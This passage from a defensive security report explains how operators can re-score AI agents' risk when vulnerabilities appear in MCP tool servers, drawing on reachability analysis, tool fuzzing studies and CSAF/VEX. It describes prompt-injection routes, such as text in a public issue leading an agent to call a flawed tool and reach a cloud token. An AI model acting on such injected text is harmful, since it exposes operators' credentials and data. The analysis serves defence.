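| Tool | Tools that the harness allows | R | R wrongly flagged | None |
| Argument or resource | Repositories usually in reach | None | None | R missed |
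| Session | Repositories in reach at the time | R, during that review only | None | None |

The first three levels cause false alarms here, while the fourth misses a real exposure. Each added fact can clear an agent, so an out-of-date fact can clear it wrongly. A program should therefore clear an agent only on facts that the operator has checked recently. An operator with hundreds of agents could save effort by keeping package and start-up data for all of them and collecting the other facts only for agents that still match an advisory. The operator would still need to keep session logs for every agent, because nobody can collect them afterwards.

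### Code reachability analysis

Teams that maintain ordinary software get similar false alarms, because a program may include a package without running the flawed part. Reachability analysis checks whether the program can run that part. It builds a call graph, a map of which functions call which, and searches for a path from an entry point, where the program starts, to the flawed function. If there is no path, the team can set the alert aside.

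In a case study by Zhou and colleagues, 92.0% of the alerts from SBOM-based scanners were false, and an analysis of function calls removed 61.9% of the false ones. Out of 100 alerts, about 35 false ones would remain alongside the 8 correct ones. *SCARVA* (2026) cites a better result for JavaScript packages, where VulTracer removed 94% of the false alerts from the scanner npm audit.

Reachability tools did less well in *VEX-Bench* (Shi, Tsien and colleagues, 2026), a test with 75 cases in which an open-source project used a package with a known flaw. Annotators with security experience judged that the flaw affected 29.3% of the projects. The researchers could test reachability tools on only the 30 cases in the Go language, because only Go has reliable records of which functions have flaws. Precision is the share of flagged projects that the flaw affects, and recall is the share of affected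 projects that the tool flags.

| Method on the 30 Go cases | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| OSV-Scanner, comparing versions | 24.1% | 100.0% |
| OSV-Scanner, with reachability | 28.6% | 85.7% |
| govulncheck, with reachability | 22.2% | 28.6% |

Going by the percentages, only seven of the 30 projects were affected, so OSV-Scanner's reachability mode missed just one. Because govulncheck needs a project that builds successfully, it finished only 19 of the cases, which partly explains its low recall.

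Language models that could inspect the code and search the web did better, although their results cover all 75 cases and so aren't directly comparable. Claude Opus 4.6 found 87.9% of the affected projects with a precision of 76.3%, and cost about $0.60 per case. GPT-5.5 raised fewer false alarms but missed more than a quarter of the affected projects. Newer models may do better, but Shi and colleagues judged each project by its source code and documented settings, so even a perfect score would not show that a model can assess Agent R's container.

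Vulnerable code can also be reachable without the flaw causing harm. In an example from *SCARVA*, the database MongoDB contains a vulnerable version of the compression library Brotli and has a code path to it, but the default configuration never selects Brotli. Agent D's situation with the path flaw is similar, because it runs the affected code harmlessly every time it uses a Git tool.

A wrong "not reachable" verdict is worse than a false alarm, because nobody looks at the alert again. In *When Static Reachability Says No*, Zięba-Kozarzewski and Grzegorzewski (2026) tested such verdicts by running two small Python programs. In asciinema, static analysis had found no path to 123 functions, but 113 of them ran. In Sublist3r, 19 of 24 such functions ran. The researchers chose these programs because the available call graphs disagreed about them, so the error rates don't apply to Python programs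 in general.

The cause of the errors is relevant to tool servers. When a user types a command, asciinema looks up the matching code and runs it. The analysis could not follow this lookup, so it missed the functions reached through it. Adding four missing links to the graph, three of them for the lookup, made 50 of the 113 functions reachable.

### When a model chooses the calls

A tool server does a similar lookup when the client sends the name of a tool, and then runs the matching function. An analysis that starts at the beginning of the server program may therefore mark every tool as unreachable. Treating every tool that the harness allows as an entry point would be safer. These entry points are easy to list for the Git server, because each tool is a Python function from which the development kit derives the tool's input format.

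In an ordinary program, the developer's code determines which functions run and often limits the values they receive. In an agent, the model chooses the tool and writes the arguments, and an outsider's text can influence both. *ToFu* (Ananto, Prevost-Avenel and colleagues, 2026) reproduced an attack in six agent frameworks in which the attacker's text determined the tool and its exact arguments. The paper therefore treats every argument that has the right form as potentially hostile. This suits re-scoring, since a widening includes every possible effect.

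The order of the tool calls isn't fixed either. *ChainFuzzer* (Wu, Yao and colleagues, 2026) points out that an agent may store one tool's output and later use it as another tool's input. Agent D might save text from a public issue in a file and open the file the next day. The text would then reach the model through a tool that seems to read only the developer's own files. Analyzing one tool at a time can't reveal this route, so the record of input sources has to include stored text and where it came from.

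### A study of 253 flaws in individual tools

Somebody has to establish which tools each flaw affects. Ananto and colleagues attempted this on a large scale. They started with 13,875 records from a public collection of MCP projects, but only 55 included a usable description of the project's tools, so they extracted the tools from the source code. They removed duplicates, projects with few users, and projects in languages other than Python and JavaScript. Many of the remaining servers did not start or needed a login, which left 273 servers with at least one working tool. These servers had 3,405 tools, of which about 1,500 ran.

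In the researchers' program, a language model reads a tool's description and selects suitable checks from a fixed set of 74, averaging about three per tool. For example, if an argument is supposed to be a file in a workspace, one check is whether the tool opens files outside that workspace. The program then calls the tool with many hostile values for 60 seconds. The model takes no part in deciding whether a call broke a limit. A tool that opens a forbidden file often returns normally, so checking only for crashes would miss the flaw.

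The program reported 508 possible flaws. The researchers reviewed them by hand, rejected 103 and removed 152 duplicates, which left 253 flaws in 343 tools on 118 servers.

| What the flaw allows | Number of flaws |
|---|---|
| Dangerous input appears unchanged in the tool's output | 115 |
| Access to files outside the permitted folder | 64 |
| Forged entries in a log | 58 |
| Requests to network addresses that the tool should refuse | 7 |
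| Disclosure of data | 5 |
| Running operating system commands | 3 |
| A temporary file remains | 1 |

The study is good evidence that flaws can be linked to tools when somebody can run the server. For each violation, the program records the call that caused it, the affected argument, the expected limit and the observed behaviour. The link has to allow several tools for one flaw. In a server for processing media files, for example, ten reports were caused by a single path flaw. Testing 1,500 tools for 60 seconds each takes about 25 hours of machine time. The manual review takes more effort, and at least part of the work would have to be repeated after each release.

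An operator should not clear an agent just because this kind of test found nothing. Three runs with the same settings each reported between 427 and 436 possible flaws, but only 342 appeared in all three. The test also can't properly examine tools that need a login or another service, and these may well have the most valuable access.

Even at the tool level, the results don't show what a flaw adds to a particular agent. For the workspace check, the researchers had to take the workspace's location from the server's configuration because the tool's description doesn't include it. More than two-thirds of the flaws concern repeated output or log entries, which may add little to what most agents can do. The 79 that involve files, network requests, data disclosure or commands are more likely to expand what an agent can affect.

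The researchers' program also left some powerful tools unflagged. It found nothing on four servers where another program, VIPER-MCP, reported exploits, all in tools that run code or commands supplied by the caller. Ananto and colleagues do not count these as flaws because the tools are meant to run such input. For re-scoring, these effects still belong to *E*(*D*).

### An illustrative deployment record and advisory extension

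A minimal deployment record for Agent R might look like this. It is an illustration, not a standard.

```yaml
# Illustration, not a standard
agent: R
recorded: 2025-12-18T09:00Z
component: pkg:pypi/mcp-server-git@2025.9.25
start_settings: {repository: /work/project}
tools_allowed: [git_status, git_diff_unstaged, git_commit]
repositories_in_reach: [/work/project]
credentials: []
network: unknown
text_from: [authors of pull requests]
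gates: {read: none, write: person}
sandbox: container
session_changes:
  - session: review-118
    repositories_added: [/work/private-library]
```

The matching addition to the advisory would describe the path flaw in terms that a program can compare with the record.

```yaml
# Illustration, not a standard
flaw: CVE-2025-68145
component: pkg:pypi/mcp-server-git
fixed_in: 2025.12.18
affected_argument: repo_path
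affected_tools: all tools with this argument
requires:
  start_settings: repository
  in_reach: a repository outside the configured one
adds:
  action: whatever the called tool does
  resource: every repository in reach
  party: no change
  gate: no change
```

In an ordinary review, Agent R has an affected version, the repository limit and tools that take the argument, but no other repository is in reach. The program would return an empty widening. During `review-118` every requirement holds, and the program could derive two new effects:

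- (author of a pull request, read the private library, no gate)
- (author of a pull request, change the private library, a person's approval)

The deployment record gives the parties and gates, and the advisory extension gives the rule for which repositories the tools can now reach. For Agent D, the comparison would stop at the missing repository limit, and for Agent W, at the empty list of allowed tools. Agent R's `network` entry is unknown, but this flaw does not depend on it. If a requirement did depend on an unknown entry, the program should mark the agent as unassessed instead of returning an empty widening.

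The maintainers could have written most of this extension when they disclosed the flaw, because the free text of GitHub's advisory already contains the precondition and the effect. They would only have needed to add the affected tools, which they could look up in their own code.

Other flaws need more than these fields. For the overwriting flaw, the extension would have to state that a read tool can also destroy a file, so that the program doesn't apply the wrong approval gate. To catch combinations such as the creation and path flaws, the program also has to add each flaw's effects to the facts about the agent and recheck the other advisories, repeating until nothing new appears.

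## From publication to a new rating: the steps and the evidence so far

Comparing an advisory with a deployment record is one step in a process that starts when something changes and ends when the operator has repaired the flaw and checked the repair. Suppose Agents R and D still run version 2025.7.1 of the Git server in December 2025, when the maintainers publish the advisory about the tool for creating repositories. For Agent D, the steps could be as follows.

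| Step | What the operator or a program does | Result for Agent D |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Receives the advisory | Creation flaw, absent from version 2025.9.25 onwards |
| Match | Compares installed versions with the affected range | Agent D runs an affected version |
| Preconditions | Checks the deployment record | The harness allows the tool, and no approval gate stands before it |
| Widening | Compares reachable effects with and without the flaw | The author of a public issue can read the folder that holds the cloud token |
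| New rating | Sets the tier and records the reason | High, as before, with the exposed token as a new reason |
| Action | Limits the harm and repairs the flaw | Block the tool, cancel the token and update the server |
| Reversal | Checks the repair and removes the effect from the rating | High, because Agent D still deploys software without approval |

Agent D's tier does not change, so the recorded reason is the only sign that anything has happened. It should list the revision of the advisory, the date of the deployment record, the new effects and any facts that nobody could confirm. If one of these changes later, a program can find every rating that depended on it.

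### Four triggers

A revised advisory can be as important a trigger as a new one. An operator who had installed version 2025.12.17 to correct the path flaw should have reopened the case after GitHub's revision of 20 December, which lists 2025.12.18 as the first corrected version. Since NIST no longer reanalyses every modified record, the operator should watch the maintainers' advisory for such changes.

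Evidence that attackers have exploited a flaw makes the repair more urgent, and raises the rating if the operator's rating includes likelihood. It doesn't change what the flaw adds to an agent. It is also a reason to search the agent's logs for earlier misuse, because attackers may have known about the flaw before the advisory was published.

The fourth trigger is a change in the deployment. *Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?* (Zhang and Zhang, 2026) examines when a user's permission for an agent should survive such a change. The changes it lists include a new tool or credential, wider access to files, a different model, a subagent (another agent that the first one starts), and a new phase of the task. An agent that moves from testing code to deploying it can cause more serious effects, even if its model, tools and settings stay the same. An operator who re-scores only after a settings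 file changes would miss this kind of change.

### When a precondition is unknown

A program needs to mark each precondition as met, not met or unknown. Suppose Agent D's record doesn't state whether the Git server can read the file that contains the cloud token. The program can work out the rating and the action twice, once assuming the server can read the file and once assuming it can't. If both are the same in each case, nobody has to look up the fact. Here the results differ, because the operator needs to cancel the token only if the server can read the file. Somebody should check the file's permissions, and until then the operator should act on the more serious result and mark the rating as provisional.

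The program has to test each unknown fact as both true and false, because assuming that the agent has every unknown permission can give the wrong result. If the program assumed that Agent D could already run any command, the flaw would seem to add nothing. Three unknown facts give eight combinations, but twenty give more than a million, so an operator with a record that incomplete should fill it in first.

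Each provisional rating also needs an owner and a deadline. Otherwise "unknown" becomes permanent, and nobody finishes assessing the agents with the worst records.

### How CSAF and VEX carry the result

The operator can store the result in the Common Security Advisory Framework (CSAF), a machine-readable format for advisories that other security tools already read. The standards organisation OASIS developed CSAF and states that version 2.0, which is also the international standard ISO/IEC 20153, supports VEX. The next version is still in draft. OASIS issued the first draft, *Common Security Advisory Framework Version 2.1*, in 2025 and a second in February 2026.

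CISA's *Vulnerability Exploitability eXchange (VEX)* (2022) lists four statuses for a product: affected, not affected, fixed and under investigation. "Under investigation" suits an agent when it is not known whether a precondition is met. A "not affected" statement can give one of five justifications.

| Justification | What must be true | Agent that might qualify |
|---|---|---|
| Component not present | The product doesn't contain the component | One without the Git server |
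| Vulnerable code not present | The component lacks the flawed code | One with a private copy of the server from which the operator deleted the creation tool |
| Vulnerable code not in execute path | The code can never run in this application | Possibly one whose harness refuses all Git tools, while that setting holds |
| Vulnerable code cannot be controlled by adversary | An attacker would first have to exploit another vulnerability | One that reads no text from outsiders |
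| Inline mitigations already exist | Built-in protection fully prevents the attack, and users can't change it | One with a fixed input check inside the server |

None of these justifications properly describes an approval gate. Inline mitigations come closest, but an operator can switch a gate off, and a person may approve a harmful request. A file permission or a missing credential has the same problem if the operator can change it. The justifications suit a supplier who ships a product with fixed limits better than an operator who sets the limits.

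The fourth justification is easy to misuse for agents. An operator who counted prompt injection as "another vulnerability" could declare almost every flaw in a local tool server harmless, including the creation flaw on Agent D. But Agent D reads text from strangers every day as part of its work, so an attacker doesn't need to find a second flaw.

The path flaw on Agent D fits none of the five justifications. The vulnerable code is present and runs, an attacker can influence the argument, and nothing blocks the attack. The flaw is harmless only because the operator never set the limit that it bypasses. CISA makes the justification optional, so the operator can give this reason as free text. A shortened CSAF entry might look like this.

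```json
{
  "cve": "CVE-2025-68145",
  "product_status": {
    "known_not_affected": ["agent-d-git-server"]
  },
  "threats": [{
    "category": "impact",
    "details": "No repository limit is set, so there is none to bypass.",
    "product_ids": ["agent-d-git-server"]
  }]
}
```

Other parts of CSAF fit the process well. Its publisher categories include "user", meaning anyone who uses a vendor's product, so an operator can issue statements about their own agents and use distribution labels to keep them inside the company. DevGuard's *CSAF & VEX Standards* explains that a package's status can depend on which chain of dependencies leads to it. The Git server could therefore be "affected" in one agent and "not affected" in another. CSAF can also describe a product that is vulnerable only when installed with another, as with the Git and filesystem servers.

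A program could watch certain fields in a CSAF document and start a re-scoring when one changes. Every CSAF document has a revision history, and its publisher can mark it "interim" to signal that rapid updates are likely. The version 2.1 draft adds a field for the first known exploitation dates.

A program that automatically applies every workaround listed in an advisory might restrict software that has no flaw. In a report on Red Hat's issue tracker, a user pointed to a CSAF file that marks some Directory Server packages as not affected because they lack the vulnerable code. The user asked why the workaround in the same file also covered unaffected products.

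### A pipeline that uses runtime logs

Radanliev, Santos and colleagues (2026), in *Execution-Bound Advisory Automation for Agentic AI*, built a pipeline that covers much of this process, from the match to a signed VEX statement. It treats a flaw as exploitable only if the agent contains the flawed component, the component was active during a recorded run, and the environment's rules permit the attack.

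Before the agent runs, the pipeline records the container, model, prompts, tool addresses and security rules. A monitoring program logs network connections, tool calls and privilege levels while the agent works. The pipeline matches the components with OSV and GitHub advisories, checks each flaw's conditions against the logs and rules, and writes the result in CSAF. Finally, it repeats the run to check that the result stays the same.

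In the paper's example, one of the agent's tools uses a library for web requests, and the library has a flaw. An attack needs an outbound connection, so the pipeline classifies the flaw as "affected" if the agent makes outbound requests and "not affected" if a network rule blocks them.

The researchers tested the pipeline on about 10,000 component entries, in what they describe as synthetic workloads of 50, 500 or 5,000 components. About 62% of the entries came from real container images and public SBOM collections. The researchers generated the other 38% to control how the components depend on each other and when they become active. Together, the workloads included 3,842 different CVEs and 6,120 cases to classify, of which 41% were affected.

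| Measure | SBOM matching alone | Pipeline with logs and rules |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | 0.71 | 0.96 |
| Recall | 0.88 | 0.92 |
| F1 | 0.78 | 0.93 |

The pipeline reduced false positives by 37% in medium workloads and by 42% in large ones. About 22% of the test items were specific to AI, such as models, prompts and tools. For these items, the pipeline's outcome differed from that of SBOM matching in 31% of cases, for example when a model-serving library had a flaw but no active endpoint.

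Some of these results are hard to reconcile. The precision and recall in the table imply that false positives fell by about 89%, far more than the reported 42%. The 31% refers to AI-specific items in one part of the paper and to vulnerability cases in another. The paper reports that SBOM matching treated all AI-specific vulnerabilities as needing action, while the pipeline classified 54% of them as not affected, which suggests a change in 54% of cases. The measurements may cover different workloads, but none of them is a reliable estimate of the improvement an operator should expect.

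More importantly, the researchers used the pipeline's own rules to set the correct answers, because independent labels of which flaws an attacker can use are rarely available for AI systems. A case counted as affected if the component matched and the logs satisfied every precondition. They then trained classifiers on data from the inventories and logs, and scored them against the rules. The F1 of 0.93 therefore measures how well a classifier reproduces the rules, partly from the same information, and not how often an attack would work. SBOM matching was also at a disadvantage because it had no access to the logs that helped define the correct answers.

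Twelve specialists reviewed a sample of 250 results, and the researchers used their conclusions to check whether the classifications were plausible. The specialists agreed well with each other (Cohen's kappa of 0.81). The panel included people from Oxford and Cisco, where two of the paper's authors work. The review is useful evidence that the rules make sense to experts, but a series of attempted attacks would have been a stronger test.

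Synthetic workloads work for measuring speed and repeatability. All 100 repeated runs gave the same results, the monitoring added 8.4% to the running time on average, and a workload with 5,000 components took about 14 minutes. But the researchers decided which components could become active and which rules applied in the generated part of the data, so that part can't show how often a real operator's records are wrong or how often a developer adds a credential without telling anyone. Radanliev and colleagues describe their results as evidence of feasibility and call for tests in production.

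### What a quiet log can establish

The pipeline's central inference is that a flaw doesn't affect an agent if the flawed code was inactive during the run. A single injected instruction can make this inference wrong. Suppose Agent D's developer never asks for a new repository, so a month of logs contains no call to the creation tool. The pipeline would classify the creation flaw as not affected. The next day, text in a public issue leads the model to call the tool for the first time, and the agent reads the folder with the cloud token.

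CISA's guidance reserves "not in execute path" for code that can never run, and CISA warns that an attacker may divert the program from its usual path. Radanliev and colleagues acknowledge that a recorded run may miss attack paths that nobody triggered, and they list hostile input to the model as a subject for future work. Repeating the run with the same harmless input doesn't help, because the same tools go unused.

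The inference is much safer when an enforced rule explains why the log shows no calls. If Agent D's network blocks all outbound connections, an injected instruction can't create one unless the agent can change the rule. The paper's example of the web request library relies on such a rule, so its conclusion would hold even without the log. An operator could adopt this part of the method and use logs only to confirm that a tool is reachable, because a missing call is weak evidence that it isn't.

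Missing data make the problem worse. When the researchers removed 10% to 30% of the logged events, their rules tended towards "not affected". They call this conservative, and it does avoid false alarms, but in re-scoring it means a broken monitoring program can make an agent look safer. "Under investigation" would be a better default.

### Delays before and after publication

Even an accurate risk score is of little use if the calculation starts too late. In *Characterizing and Modeling the GitHub Security Advisories Review Pipeline*, Segal, Segal and colleagues (2026) measured review delays in GitHub's advisory database up to August 2025. GitHub had reviewed only 8.2% of the 288,604 advisories. The rest were awaiting review, concerned software outside the package registries that GitHub supports, or didn't describe a valid vulnerability. Dependabot, GitHub's automatic alert service, uses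 only reviewed advisories, so an operator who relies on it gets no alerts about the others.

The delay depends on where an advisory comes from. These figures cover reviewed advisories published after June 2022, when GitHub had finished importing older NVD records.

| Delay in days | Maintainers' advisories on GitHub | Advisories from NVD |
|---|---|---|
| Publication to review, median | 0.45 | 0.84 |
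| Publication to review, slowest tenth | More than 2.95 | More than 13.55 |
| Corrected version to review, median | 2.04 | 27.69 |
| Corrected version to review, slowest quarter | More than 12.18 | More than 127.23 |
| Corrected version to review, slowest tenth | More than 78.99 | More than 672.70 |

The advisory for the creation flaw was among the slowest tenth of maintainers' advisories. Going by its version number, the release without the tool came out on 25 September 2025, 83 days before the advisory.

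Segal and colleagues also built a queueing model in which advisories that reach NVD first wait longer before they join the review queue. In the model, reducing their share from 47% to 10% cuts the average time from corrected version to review from 129 to 67 days. These averages are far above the medians because a few advisories wait for years. The researchers chose the model's rates to match the observed averages, so the result illustrates the delay from the slower route but doesn't predict what a policy change would achieve.

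Attackers can exploit a flaw before its advisory has been reviewed. In a guest article for VentureBeat, the engineer Nik Kale reports that attackers exploited a flaw in Langflow, a tool for building AI applications, 20 hours after its disclosure, although nobody had published a working attack. A flaw in Marimo, a Python notebook, was exploited after 9 hours and 41 minutes. The median review of a maintainer's advisory takes about 11 hours, so an operator who waited for the alert could have received it after attackers had already exploited the Marimo flaw.

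Two fast cases don't establish a typical time. The same article cites a report by the security firm Rapid7, in which the median time from a CVE's publication to its listing among CISA's known exploited flaws was five days. GitHub reviewed 95.4% of maintainers' advisories within five days, but only 78.2% of those from NVD. Rapid7's figure covers only flaws that attackers exploited, and an attack may occur well before the listing. The flaws in the Git server may also attract fewer attackers than flaws in a service that anyone on the internet can contact.

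An operator can avoid much of the delay by following the maintainers' advisories directly and treating GitHub's later review as a possible revision. This doesn't remove the delay between the release of the corrected version and the advisory. During that time, attackers can study the fix to find the flaw, but re-scoring can't begin because it depends on the advisory.

### Patching everything at once

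Some operators may not need re-scoring, because they could install every corrected version immediately. For Agent R, restarting a container takes a minute, while checking the preconditions could take an hour. Installing new releases promptly also protects against flaws that have no advisory yet. For example, an October 2025 update of the Git server protected against the creation flaw before its advisory was published.

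This policy is enough when a corrected version exists, automatic tests can catch a bad update, and the flaw has left no lasting damage. These conditions often fail. Shifat and colleagues found no corrected version for about one in five entries in their count of fixes, and the dispute over MCP's local command interface produced no patch in the development kits. A new release can also be harmful. For example, some users of Cline's command-line version 2.3.0 found an unexpected second agent on their machines.

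An update also doesn't cancel a stolen credential such as Agent D's cloud token. The operator has to know that the flaw exposed the token, and the widening provides that information.

As a middle course, Kale recommends in VentureBeat that teams update a small test group within four hours when a critical flaw affects their most exposed services. If they can't, he says they should disable the affected function, change the credentials or take the service off the internet. His filter for urgent flaws checks first for known exploitation, then for an EPSS score of at least 0.088, then for a CVSS score of at least 7.0. In the study he cites of 28,377 vulnerabilities, the filter caught 85.6% of exploited flaws and reduced urgent work by about 95%.

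Such a filter is a sensible way to order updates, but its inputs are the same for every agent, so it can't identify which agents need new credentials. For the path flaw, even the result of the severity step depends on whose score is used, since NIST's 9.1 passes the threshold and GitHub's 6.4 does not.

### Keeping permissions narrow

An operator could also give every agent so little authority that most flaws hardly matter. Agent R, which runs in a container without credentials, comes close to this. Narrow permissions and regular updates may be enough for an agent with one fixed task.

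The protection has to come from something other than the flawed component. Zhang and Zhang prove that a changing agent can't exceed the limit its user set, but their proof assumes, among other things, that a tool never does more than the monitoring program can tell from the request. The overwriting flaw breaks that assumption, because a request to show differences can erase a file. The Git server's repository limit also failed, because the server itself was supposed to enforce it. A container with read-only files would still have worked in both cases.

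Narrow permissions are harder to maintain for an agent like D, whose work varies. Zhang and Zhang point out that a fixed, narrow permission eventually stops a useful agent from finishing its tasks or requires repeated confirmations that people tire of. The three developers in the case from Salomon and colleagues switched off confirmations for that reason, which gave their agents more authority than a moderately broad set of permissions would have.

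No published study appears to compare these policies on the same agents, so any ranking relies on argument. Re-scoring is most useful for operators who have many agents with different permissions, take days to install updates, or have credentials that someone may need to cancel. Even then, it works better alongside the other two policies, because installing updates promptly shortens the time an attacker can use a flaw, and narrow permissions leave fewer effects to calculate.

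### Automatic suspension of grants

If attacks can begin within ten hours, an operator who is asleep when the advisory appears may respond too late. A program could automatically suspend a grant until someone has assessed the agent. Zhang and Zhang allow a monitoring program to reduce an agent's authority freely, but they require separate conditions for increasing it. Evidence produced by the agent itself should never raise its authority above the limit the user originally set. Their argument is theoretical, and they don't measure how often suspensions would interrupt useful work.

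Published figures on false alerts suggest that if a package match alone triggered suspensions, many would be unnecessary. At the 0.71 precision that Radanliev and colleagues report for SBOM matching, 29 of every 100 suspensions would be unnecessary, which is enough to annoy most developers. In the case study by Zhou and colleagues, 92% of alerts were false, which would mean 92 unnecessary suspensions in every 100. Neither study examined suspensions, and each uses its own definition of a false alert.

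Let *q* be the probability that the flaw can cause harm in this deployment, *a* the probability of an attack before the repair if it can, *H* the harm from an attack and *C* the cost of the suspension. Suspending the grant is worthwhile if

*q* × *a* × *H* > *C*

Suspension costs the operator *C* whether the match is right or wrong. Suppose, with invented figures, that losing Agent D's deployment token for a day costs $1,000, and that an attack would cost $500,000 and has a 1% probability. Suspension then avoids an expected loss of $3,550 if *q* is 0.71, which is more than it costs, but only $400 if *q* is 0.08. The quality of the match can therefore determine whether automatic suspension is worthwhile, even when the flaw and the agent are the same.

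Blocking only the creation tool would stop this flaw and barely disrupt the work of Agent D's developer, so a program could reasonably do it on a package match alone. Suspending the token would stop every deployment, so it would be better to wait until the preconditions are confirmed or a person decides. Neither measure replaces cancelling the token if the flaw has exposed it.

Suspension can also reduce security elsewhere. If a program suspends Agent R and the team's merging software treats a missing review as approval, unreviewed code gets merged. An agent that loses a grant mid-task may leave a system half changed. And if suspensions are often wrong, developers will look for ways around them, as they do with repeated confirmation prompts. The program should therefore show the developer which effect it is blocking, and an operator should be able to overrule the suspension by recording a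 reason.

In OpenVEX, another format for VEX statements, the author issues a new statement once a product has the patch, so that scanners stop their alerts. For an agent, the operator should first confirm which version is running, because a tool server that started before the update may still use the old code. The program can then recalculate the effects and restore only the grant it suspended. Restoring a complete copy of the old settings could bring back a permission that someone had removed in the meantime.
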